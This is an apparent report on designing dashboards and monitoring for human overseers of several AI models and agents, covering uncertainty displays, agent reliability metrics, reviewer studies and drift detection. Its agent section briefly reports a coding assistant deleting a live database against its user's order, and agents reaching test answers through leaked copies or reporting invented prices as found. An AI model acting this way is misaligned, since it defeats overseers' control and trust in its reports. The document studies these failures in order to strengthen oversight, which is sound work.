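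Averaging predictions or picking one can go wrong when the models aren't equally reliable. Suppose one model predicts 10 admissions and another predicts 20, and the second model's errors are independent of the first's and typically twice as large. The weights calculated earlier give a best estimate of 12, whereas averaging gives 15 and picking the less reliable model gives 20. Even when the dashboard draws both lines clearly, the overseer also needs to know how large each model's past errors were.

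### Five ways to show uncertainty

The next table shows the same forecast in five formats. The ward has 12 free beds. The most likely number of admissions tomorrow is 8, and there is a 15% chance of more than 12.

| Format | What the overseer would see | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | "8 admissions, 95% interval 2 to 17" | The most trusted display in Padilla and colleagues' first experiment, but among the worst for predicting the trend |
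| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots, each an equally likely outcome, with 3 above the line for 12 beds | Belongs to a family of displays that often outperformed intervals in studies cited by Padilla and colleagues |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | An animation that shows one possible number at a time, above 12 in about 3 frames of 20 | Improved people's judgements of distributions in studies cited by *Striking a Balance* |
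| Count | "More than 12 admissions on 15 of 100 days like this" | Recommended in research cited by *Striking a Balance* as closer to everyday experience |
| Fading colour | An amber tile that becomes greyer as the forecast becomes less certain | The closest result is from Zou and colleagues, where faint lines made people perceive a narrower range |

The interval is compact, but the overseer can't read the chance of running out of beds from it. The dot plot shows that chance as three dots out of 20. But not every display of a full distribution does better. In the first experiment in *Striking a Balance*, people who saw smooth density curves made larger errors than those who saw all the separate forecasts.

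Animation is a poor way to show rare events on a busy screen. If an event has a 6% chance of happening, someone who watches 20 independent frames has a 29% chance of never seeing it. Animations also take time to watch, and the overseer can't compare two models at a glance.

For yes-or-no alerts, the best default is probably a count, such as "6 of the last 100 alerts were true", which takes little space and includes the number of cases. But the count will vary by chance. If the true PPV is constant at 6%, the count will be between 2 and 11 about 97% of the time. The team should therefore avoid drawing attention to a drop from 8 to 4, and should show the longer record on the model's panel.

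Fading the colours of models with few alerts could prevent a model with ten alerts from looking as firmly good or bad as one with a thousand, but it could also make a new model's serious failure easy to miss. A safer design would keep the colour at full strength whenever such a model is outside its limit, and write "few cases" beside it.

### Marking the more reliable models

A display can also make the more reliable models stand out. In 1996, Montgomery and Sorkin marked the elements of a display by their reliability and found that observers could use the marks to give more weight to the more reliable ones. Their task was a simple visual one, though, and an overseer's decisions involve much more than combining a few readings.

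Zou and colleagues recruited 900 people for a second experiment, which tested thicker and darker lines. They reduced the climate forecasts to nine lines and emphasised those closest to the other forecasts. People could still recognise the overall pattern, but when the outlying lines were very faint, they judged the highest plausible temperature to be lower.

In this experiment, emphasis showed how much a forecast agreed with the others, not how accurate its model had been. The result suggests that moderate emphasis does little harm, but it doesn't show that people would give a better model more weight. It also suggests that if a dashboard fades a weak model's output, the overseer may overlook it when that model is the only one to predict a serious problem. Line width may be safer than fading, because a thin line remains visible.

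Another design, proposed in *AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024), stacks robot faces above each possible answer, with one face for every model that supports it. Details of each face show how developers built the model. The method first removes the less accurate models, so it suits a group of roughly equal ones. On a dashboard with unequal models, a tall stack of weak models could look more convincing than one good model.

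### Whether to show cautious probabilities

If people tend to be overconfident, a team might consider showing them more cautious probabilities than the model's record supports. A November 2026 experiment, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, seems at first to support this. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. After 100 practice images, they saw predictions from a model that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

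The participants then judged new images without the AI. Only those who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. They had learned to give fewer extreme answers, and their expected calibration error fell by about 5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

This result is useful for training people, but it doesn't justify putting cautious probabilities on a live dashboard. The experiment measured people's judgements after the AI was removed, while an overseer makes decisions with the models' outputs on screen. Cautious probabilities from one model would push its alerts too far down a list sorted by probability. Calibrated probabilities also did no detectable harm, since the people who saw them stayed about as well calibrated as before. A hospital could use cautious probabilities in training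 exercises and keep calibrated ones on the dashboard.

### How hurricane forecasters keep score

Hurricane forecasters also work with several models of unequal quality, and they publish the errors. The US National Hurricane Center issues annual verification reports, trends in model errors, and a database of errors in its official forecasts since 1970. The database covers the same cases as two simple baseline models, allowing a fair comparison. The annual report examines the accuracy and possible biases of the official forecasts and the models available in real time (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*).

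The latest full report covers 2025. CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary from a research institute at Colorado State University, says that official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths were more accurate than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time. Forecasts of storm strength were less accurate because some storms intensified rapidly. In the eastern Pacific, path errors were 15% to 30% below the recent average.

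Google DeepMind's model began issuing public forecasts in June 2025 and had the lowest overall error for Atlantic storm paths that year, according to a chart published by Michigan Public (2025). A preliminary ranking in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here’s What That Means* (2025) placed it first for both path and strength and the main US weather model last. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through September 6, 2026, its path forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its strength forecasts roughly matched them.

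One overall grade for each model would hide important differences. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths very well in 2025 but was no better than a simple baseline at predicting their strength, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster could sensibly follow such a model on a storm's path and ignore it on strength. Similarly, a hospital model that predicts several events needs a separate record for each.

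A single success can also receive too much attention. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how DeepMind's model predicted from the start which stretch of the Florida coast Hurricane Isaias would hit in October 2026, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. That was impressive, but the two seasons of results are better evidence. Even a season is a fairly small sample. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tropical storms and 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic in 2025, and repeated forecasts of the same storm are not independent.

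One AI model's success is weak evidence of how well the others perform. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, discusses an analysis that sorted hurricane models into three groups after Isaias. The National Weather Service says the hurricane centre tested AI tools with its partners before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then gained experience with the models during the 2025 season.

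Like forecasters, hospitals can keep a separate record for each model, compare models on the same cases and include simple baselines. They will find it harder to get feedback as quickly, because forecasters learn within days where a storm went, whereas hospitals face the late and altered outcomes described earlier.

### A sample alert row and model panel

The following mock-up uses the invented sepsis model. An alert row might contain these parts.

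| Part of the row | Example | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Third in the queue, sorted by the chance that the alert is true | Proposed. The expected gain comes from a calculation |
| Patient and event | Bed 14, possible sepsis within 4 hours | Proposed |
| Model | Sepsis model, version 2 | Proposed |
| Track record | "6 of the last 100 alerts were true" | Partly tested. Knocton and colleagues disclosed a different error rate, which raised trust but did not improve detection |
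| Comparison | "15 times the average risk" | Proposed |
| Other models | "Deterioration model: no alert" | Partly tested. In the used-car experiment, separate assessments led people to follow more right and wrong advice |
| Date | "Outcomes to 28 November" | Proposed |

Clicking on the model's name would open a panel with the longer record.

| Part of the panel | Example | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
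| True alerts | 24 of 400 (6%, 95% interval 4% to 9%) | Partly tested. People trust intervals but often misunderstand them |
| Events caught | 24 of 40 (60%, 95% interval 45% to 74%) | Proposed |
| Periods without an alert | Sepsis followed in 16 of 9,600 (0.2%) | Proposed |
| Calibration of alerts | Average stated risk 9%, observed rate 6% | Proposed |
| Patient groups | Surgical: 2 of 90 alerts true. Medical: 22 of 310 | Proposed |
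| What the model uses | Vital signs, blood tests and age | Partly tested. Pharmer and colleagues had better results after explaining what their aid considered |
| Last successful check | 4 December, 06:00 | Proposed |

The panel shows counts for each patient group because percentages alone would make the results look more certain than they are. The surgical PPV is 2%, compared with 7% for medical patients, but its 95% interval runs from 1% to 8%. The team should look into the difference, but it doesn't yet have enough surgical cases to mark the model as worse for those patients.

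## Supervising many AI agents from one screen

The sample panel for the sepsis model is designed for predictions that soon turn out true or false. AI agents' work doesn't fit that form as easily. An agent may search the web, edit files, write code or issue a refund, and may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. One person may supervise several agents at once.

### What changes when the models are agents

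An agent's results are harder to score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. It isn't obvious whether to count that as a success. Even in a popular customer-service test, researchers who checked 50 airline tasks found errors in 24. In another test, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could find the answers in a folder they had access to or on websites that had copied the test. Failures are also harder to trace. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that the cause may be spread over many decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

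Models also change quickly. Between January 2026 and the tracker's latest update, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models, and the Princeton team had not yet been able to test one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. On one of the two tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. A team that upgrades its agents therefore can't assume that the old record still applies or that the new model is better. If many agents run on the same model, a bad upgrade can affect all of them at once, and they may make the same errors even without a bad upgrade.

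The largest difference is that agents take actions themselves. A false sepsis alert wastes a nurse's time, but Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had forbidden it to. A dashboard that reports such a deletion afterwards is too late to prevent it. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits in a small, separate program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent proposes.

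### What agent dashboards show

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a dashboard for organisations that run thousands of agents. Its charts show how agents run, what stage each has reached, and how often people intervene. Clicking on a chart opens a conversation with a language model that explains the trends. The description doesn't mention any record of how often each agent's finished work was correct.

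AgentGUI, an open-source program for running several agents at once, shows much more about each one. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that looks like an office, with a desk for every agent. The overseer can open a desk to see the agent's actions, how long each step took, the files it produced and how much text it processed, which largely determines the cost. These details are more helpful for investigating a particular task than for deciding which of ten agents to check.

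Some products offer a reliability figure. Credal's *Agent Reliability Score* gives an agent one number and labels anything from 80 to 100 "Excellent". Customers can see accuracy, speed, cost and faithfulness to sources for each test case, and run each case several times to measure consistency. This is more detail than most dashboards provide, but the results come from the customer's test cases, which may be easier than the agent's real work.

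The usual indicators are easy to misread. "Finished" means that the agent stopped, and "completed" may mean only that the expected files exist. A low cost can come from efficiency or from skipping a check. Few interventions can mean that the agent rarely needs help or that nobody is watching it. An intervention that appears successful is also hard to judge, because no one knows what the agent would have done without it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes randomizing whether the test software intervenes at each suitable point, then comparing the final results. This would be practical in a test environment, but an overseer could hardly leave it to chance whether to intervene in a dangerous live action.

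### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most complete attempt so far to measure agents' reliability separately from their average success rate. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks that had passed the check for errors.

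Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check for rule violations. The table lists the twelve resulting metrics, with the lowest and highest scores on the Princeton tracker. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

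| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range for 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether repeated attempts use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost and time are | 0.68–0.81 |
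| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats or tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How well stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
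| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the easiest to work through. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

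(2*p* − 1)².

Suppose one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds in three attempts out of five on every task. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An overseer can give the four tasks the first agent fails to somebody else, but has to check everything the second agent does.

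An earlier version of the formula scored a task zero unless all five attempts agreed. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, compared with 55% to 87% now. The newer results include more models and a repaired test set-up, but much of the change probably comes from the formula, as with JPMorgan's risk figure.

Discrimination is calculated as it is for other models, but using the agent's own confidence. An agent that gets eight tasks right and two wrong has 16 pairs of one right and one wrong result. If the right result has the higher confidence in 12 of those pairs, discrimination is 12/16, or 0.75, which equals the best value in the table. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, scored only 0.54. Sending its least confident results to a reviewer would be little better at catching errors than picking results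 at random.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but agents' confidence was still a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. Agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

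The slow progress may partly result from how the score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and even the lowest robustness score was 0.84, so that third had little room to rise. The researchers also used only two tests, a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one set of supporting software for each. Rabanser and colleagues add that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. The trend in their first draft, if extended in a straight line, would have reached perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

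A high reliability score doesn't mean an agent is usually right, and this is the more immediate problem for a dashboard. One agent on the tracker has a reliability of 0.76 and an accuracy of 27.6%, while another has a reliability of 0.73 and an accuracy of 52.8%. The metrics are designed to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The team should show accuracy beside any reliability score.

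### Why safety stays out of the average

The researchers calculate a safety score but leave it out of the overall figure, because averaging can hide rare disasters. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

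An agent that did the worst kind of harm in 1 task out of 100 would get a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, that agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an otherwise identical agent that never broke a rule. The safety score alone isn't enough either, because an agent with four minor violations in 100 tasks would also get 0.99. The researchers therefore treat any decline in the safety metrics as a separate, hard limit. On a dashboard, this means keeping a list of serious violations visible however good the averages are.

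A team can collect some of these metrics from live work, including compliance, harm and calibration. Measuring consistency and robustness requires repeating tasks and deliberately breaking tools, which a team should not do with real customer refunds. It could run those tests on a copy of its systems whenever a supplier changes the model version. The right limits depend on how the output is used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

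### What happens when people check agents' work

Human review protects against errors only if the reviewer notices them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people who used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

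In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes and 10 of 12 at comparing aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

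The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. However, participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

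In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
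| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they didn't find more errors. They were also more confident when they missed an error. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own record listed it as met. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit or loss in accuracy.

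Zhao and colleagues had better results with AgentGUI. Eight participants answered questions about recordings of agents at work, such as how an agent had spent its time or what files it had made. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One participant's score of 50% on the existing dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. The questions asked what the agent had done, which is easier than judging whether it was right, and participants weren't supervising anything live.

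AgentGUI can also have a language model audit the agents. In a separate test with 50 runs for each of four worker models, completion rose after one audit and a second attempt, from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the strongest. A run counted as complete if the required files existed, and the test had no comparison group that got a second attempt without an audit.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested people while they supervised several coding agents. With its display, they finished more work and ran about one more agent at a time than with the usual tools. Their rating of how much they trusted the agents' output hardly changed, from 4.50 to 4.69. Running more agents is useful if the agents are good, but if they aren't, each extra one leaves the overseer less time to catch errors.

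None of these studies gave people each agent's track record, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether such records help someone who supervises many agents. Foster recommends showing agents' capabilities, track record and confidence, but the recommendation isn't based on a test. Rabanser and colleagues call the wider question of how well agents work with people "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". The closest evidence comes from research on simpler aids, where telling people an error rate changed their trust more than their accuracy, so the case for per-agent records rests mainly on arithmetic.

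### Ten agents with 95% completion

Suppose ten agents have each attempted 100 tasks and the dashboard shows 95% completion. Nine agents completed 98 tasks each and the tenth completed 68, for a total of 950 out of 1,000. The dashboard would show the same figure if every agent had completed 95. An overseer who applied the average to the tenth agent would expect 5 failures in its next 100 tasks, but at its past rate it would fail about 32. That agent caused 32 of the 50 failures, so the overseer has good reason to investigate it first.

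A better display would have a row for each agent, with the weakest first. In this invented example, a person has also checked 20 of each agent's completed tasks.

| Agent | Completed | 95% interval | Checked results that were correct | Tasks since last version change | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 10 | 68 of 100 | 58% to 76% | 18 of 20 | 100 | No |
| Agent 4 | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% | 13 of 20 | 35 | Yes |
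| Eight others | 98 of 100 each | 93% to 99% | 19 or 20 of 20 | 100 | No |

Agent 4 may be the more urgent problem. It finishes nearly all its tasks, but about a third of its checked results were wrong, and nobody approves its actions before it takes them. A display that showed only completion rates would rank it among the best agents.

A gap as large as Agent 10's shows up quickly. If the team investigates any agent that fails three or more of its first 20 tasks, there is about a 98% chance that it will flag an agent that completes 68% of its tasks, and about a 6% chance that it will flag at least one of the nine good agents. With only 15 tasks each, those chances fall to 90% and 3%.

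Smaller gaps in reliability take much longer to detect. If the weak agent completed 93% of its tasks instead of 68%, the team would need about 200 tasks per agent. Investigating any agent with ten or more failures would then catch the weak one 90% of the time, with a 7% chance of wrongly suspecting at least one of the others. An agent that does five tasks a week would take about nine months to reach 200, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

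These figures assume the team knows which tasks failed. A program can count missing files, but a person usually has to judge whether finished work is correct. At the pace of the Magentic-UI study, checking 20 results from each of ten agents would take almost 13 hours. If reviewers caught 13 of every 24 errors, as in that study, the chance of catching an agent with a 32% error rate after 20 checks would drop from 98% to about 70%. It may be better to check fewer results thoroughly, or to use tasks with known answers.

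Before replacing Agent 10, the overseer should find out whether it simply gets harder work. All the models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* were less accurate on GAIA's harder tasks. The team could test this by giving 20 of Agent 10's tasks to another agent, ideally on a copy of the system, and comparing the results.

A run of 100 tasks without serious harm can't show that an agent is safe. An agent that does serious harm in one task out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 without doing any. A team would need to see about 3,000 tasks without serious harm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Until then, a person should approve any action that can't be undone, even if the agent's row on the dashboard is green.

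## Testing the dashboard with its users and keeping it current

Designers can't reliably predict how people will use a screen. Before their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues predicted that separate assessments would help people most when the assessments disagreed, but showing disagreement changed almost nothing. A team should therefore test its dashboard before launch with the people who will use it. After launch, the team has to keep measuring the models, because a record that was accurate in January may be wrong by June.

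### A test with planted errors

Overseers can try out the dashboard on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the models got wrong. The team then compares how often the overseers override wrong outputs with how often they override right ones. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better the overseers are at telling good outputs from bad. A questionnaire about trust can't replace this test, because in the sonar experiment described earlier, telling people the false alarm rate raised their trust but didn't make them better at finding mines.

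The comparison has to use rates, not totals. In the used-car experiment, people overrode right advice about twice as many times as wrong advice, but only because they received three times as much right advice.

The team needs a separate gap for each model. Overseers might catch most of a falls model's errors and almost none of a sepsis model's, and averaging the gaps would hide that difference, just as a merged dashboard would.

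Real mistakes from each model's past make better test material than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The test should also include cases where a patient deteriorated and no model raised an alert. If experts have to decide the correct answers, they should do so without seeing the models' outputs, as the car experts did.

The team can also ask the overseer for a first answer before showing any advice, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, to learn what the overseer would have decided alone. A count of how often final answers match the AI's includes cases in which the overseer would have agreed anyway. However, answering first may make people more independent than they would be on a busy ward, so the team could ask for first answers in only some cases.

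Mishra and colleagues excluded 12 people who twice failed a short quiz about the task and the advice. A hospital can't exclude nurses who misunderstand its dashboard, so if several of them misread a figure, the team should change the figure or the training before continuing.

### How many people and how many cases

Small tests can miss real differences. With 240 people making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference in accuracy between two halves of the sample. For two groups of 60, the difference had to be 5.9 points. Showing the separate assessments raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. (The 3.7-point figure matches a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only. A two-sided test would need a difference of about 4.2 points.)

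For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

*n* = 15.7*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *δ* is the difference to detect. In the used-car experiment, *σ* was 11.5 points. At that value, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 42 people in total, a 5-point difference about 170, and a 2.2-point difference about 860.

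Few hospitals have even 42 overseers, but a hospital can ask each one to judge more cases. If everyone in the used-car experiment had had the same 64% chance of judging each case correctly, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about what the researchers observed. Using a statistical model, the researchers also found almost no difference in accuracy between people, but large differences in difficulty between cases. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from giving each person only 16 cases.

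Suppose 12 overseers each judge 100 cases with the old display and 100 with the new one. The team could then detect a difference in accuracy of about 6 percentage points, provided the new display helps all the overseers about equally. Half the overseers should start with the new display, and the team should vary which set of cases goes with which display from one overseer to another.

The gap between the two override rates is harder to measure because it depends on the wrong outputs, which are fewer. If 25 of every 100 outputs are wrong, the same 12 overseers could detect only changes of about 14 points or more in the gap. Making half of the outputs wrong would lower that threshold to about 12 points, but overseers would probably become more suspicious than they are at work. When alerts have a low PPV, the true ones are scarce instead. A realistic sample of 100 alerts with a PPV of 6% contains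 only six true ones, so the team may have to add more, which makes the test less realistic.

For more complicated designs, researchers often find the sample size by simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot study of 57 people, replaced the pilot's effect sizes with the ones it aimed to detect, and used the model to simulate experiments. The share of simulated experiments that give a significant result estimates the chance that the real one will. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a similar method to set a target of 400 participants. It needed more than 400 people to finish the study, because exclusions reduced the 486 who did to 420.

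A test with a handful of overseers is still worth running. It is too small to detect a slight difference between two displays, but if ten out of ten overseers accept the same dangerous error, that is reason enough to delay the launch.

### A proposed substitution test

Planted errors show whether overseers catch individual mistakes, but not whether they would notice that a whole model had got worse while the summary figure stayed the same. A substitution test could measure this directly, though it is still only a proposal.

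Suppose a test dashboard shows three models, each with a PPV of 40% and the same number of alerts. Halfway through the test, the team secretly changes the results by choosing which recorded cases to show.

| | PPV before | PPV after |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% |
| Model C | 40% | 10% |
| All alerts | 40% | 40% |

Overseers learn the outcome after each alert. The team measures whether they start to accept Model C's alerts less often than those from Model B, whose performance hasn't changed. The team also tracks a second group, for whom no model changes, to see how much behaviour drifts anyway. Model B's alerts can also be used to check for changes in system-wide trust, because its own performance can't explain any change in how people treat them.

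A statistical test using only Model C's alerts would need about 16 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If overseers still treat Models B and C alike after 50 alerts from each, they aren't using the evidence they have seen. Testing overseers again with a pooled list, a list with model names, and a list with names and track records would show which display helps.

Overseers may fail this test even though the dashboard is safe, because an automatic warning would have caught Model C. The team should run the test once with the warnings off and again with them on. It should tell participants beforehand that the models may make mistakes, explain the substitution afterwards, and never run the test with live patients.

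### How a pool dilutes one model's decline

After launch, the automatic warnings need a separate limit for each model, because a decline in one model barely affects the pooled PPV. Suppose ten models each supply a tenth of the alerts and all have a PPV of 20%. If one model's PPV halves to 10%, the pooled PPV falls by only one percentage point, to 19%.

The number of alerts needed to detect a fall from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub> is about

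*n* = [(1.96√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]²,

again for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success. If the team watches the failing model alone, it needs about 107 of that model's alerts. If it watches only the pool, it needs about 12,400 alerts, of which about 1,240 come from the failing model. At five alerts a day from each model, that is three weeks compared with eight months.

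The delay gets longer as the dashboard covers more models. With 20 equally active models, the failing one would raise about 2,500 alerts before its decline showed in the pooled results.

Watching ten models separately creates more chances of a false alarm. Testing each model at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance at about 5%. The team would then need about 189 alerts from the failing model to detect the problem, which would take a little over five weeks. This is still much faster than watching the pool. These times assume that the team soon learns whether an alert was true. If outcomes take a month to arrive, detection takes a month longer.

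### Control charts for continuous checking

A dashboard checks its models all the time, and repeating an ordinary test every day would soon produce false alarms. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running score for each model. To detect a fall in PPV from 20% to 10%, the chart compares how likely each result would be at the two values. The score changes by

- ln(0.9/0.8) = +0.12 after a false alert
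- ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 after a true alert.

The score can't go below zero, and the chart signals when the score reaches a limit. While the PPV is 20%, true alerts arrive often enough to keep bringing the score back down. When the PPV is 10%, the score rises by about 0.04 per alert on average.

The team chooses the limit by weighing how quickly the chart detects the fall against how often it gives a false signal. With a limit of 3, the chart takes about 65 alerts on average to detect the fall and gives a false signal about once every 500 alerts. With a limit of 5, it takes roughly 120 alerts to detect the fall and gives a false signal roughly once every 4,000. If ten models raise a combined 50 alerts a day, the lower limit would cause a false signal about every ten days and the higher one about every 80 days.

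Someone has to respond when a chart shows a possible problem. Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026), in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, recommend choosing in advance two or three triggers for a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration or worse results for one group of patients. They also recommend a standing group with the authority to recalibrate a model, change how staff use it or suspend it. They don't test this approach, but agreeing on the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

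### Recalibration and new versions

If a model's probabilities have become too high, the team can often correct them without retraining. Suppose alerts with a displayed probability of 20% are now true only 10% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 4/9 turns 20% into 10% and 50% into about 31%. This recalibration makes the displayed probabilities accurate again, but the alerts are still only half as likely to be true as before.

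The team should look for the cause before recalibrating. If the event has become rarer, lower probabilities are correct. If a laboratory feed has failed, it needs repair, and a model recalibrated in the meantime will give probabilities that are too low once the feed is working again.

When a model's version changes, the team should start a new track record. An old record can hide a bad update, just as pooling models hides a bad one. If 80 of the old version's 400 alerts were true and the new version's PPV is only 10%, the combined record will still show a PPV of about 18% after 107 new alerts. An old record can also make a good update look worse than it is, as it would have with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which had roughly twice the PPV of the first.

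Before switching to a new version, the team can run both versions on the same recent cases and start the new version's record with its results, marked as a trial. The old record can stay on the model's panel, labelled with its version number. If the team changes only the alert threshold, it needs to recalculate PPV and sensitivity but can keep the AUROC.

Suppliers may not announce every change, but a team can catch some silent updates by regularly running a fixed set of cases, like the ten benchmark examinations that the Montreal team ships with each model. For most predictive models, any difference in the output means something has changed. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a team has to compare their success rates over many runs.

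### What hospitals do in practice

Few hospitals monitor their models this thoroughly. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), a study based on interviews with 21 experts, found no example of a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI. Many organisations had performance dashboards, but there was little agreement about which figures to track. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

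The interviewees also disagreed about who should do the monitoring. One computer scientist said that it wasn't a job for machine learning researchers, that hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed by old software, and that no existing role fit naturally. A legal expert was wary of leaving it to doctors, comparing this to taking every football player except the goalkeeper off the pitch. Staff turnover made the problem worse, because the people who understood a model often left for better-paid work.

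The researchers argue that hospitals may even benefit from not looking, since they are less likely to be held liable for harm they didn't know about. This is their interpretation, and the interviews can't show how common the motive is. The researchers found some of the 21 experts they interviewed through personal contacts, and nearly all worked in the United States.

One interviewee suggested copying the US rules for hospital laboratories, which require each laboratory to have a named director who is responsible for its tests. An oversight dashboard could similarly show the name of the person responsible for each model on that model's panel. Adding the name would take almost no effort, and a blank space would show that nobody is responsible for the model.

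Hospitals could also share the work. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that processes images inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. They ran two commercial AI tools on past chest X-rays, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another. The results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

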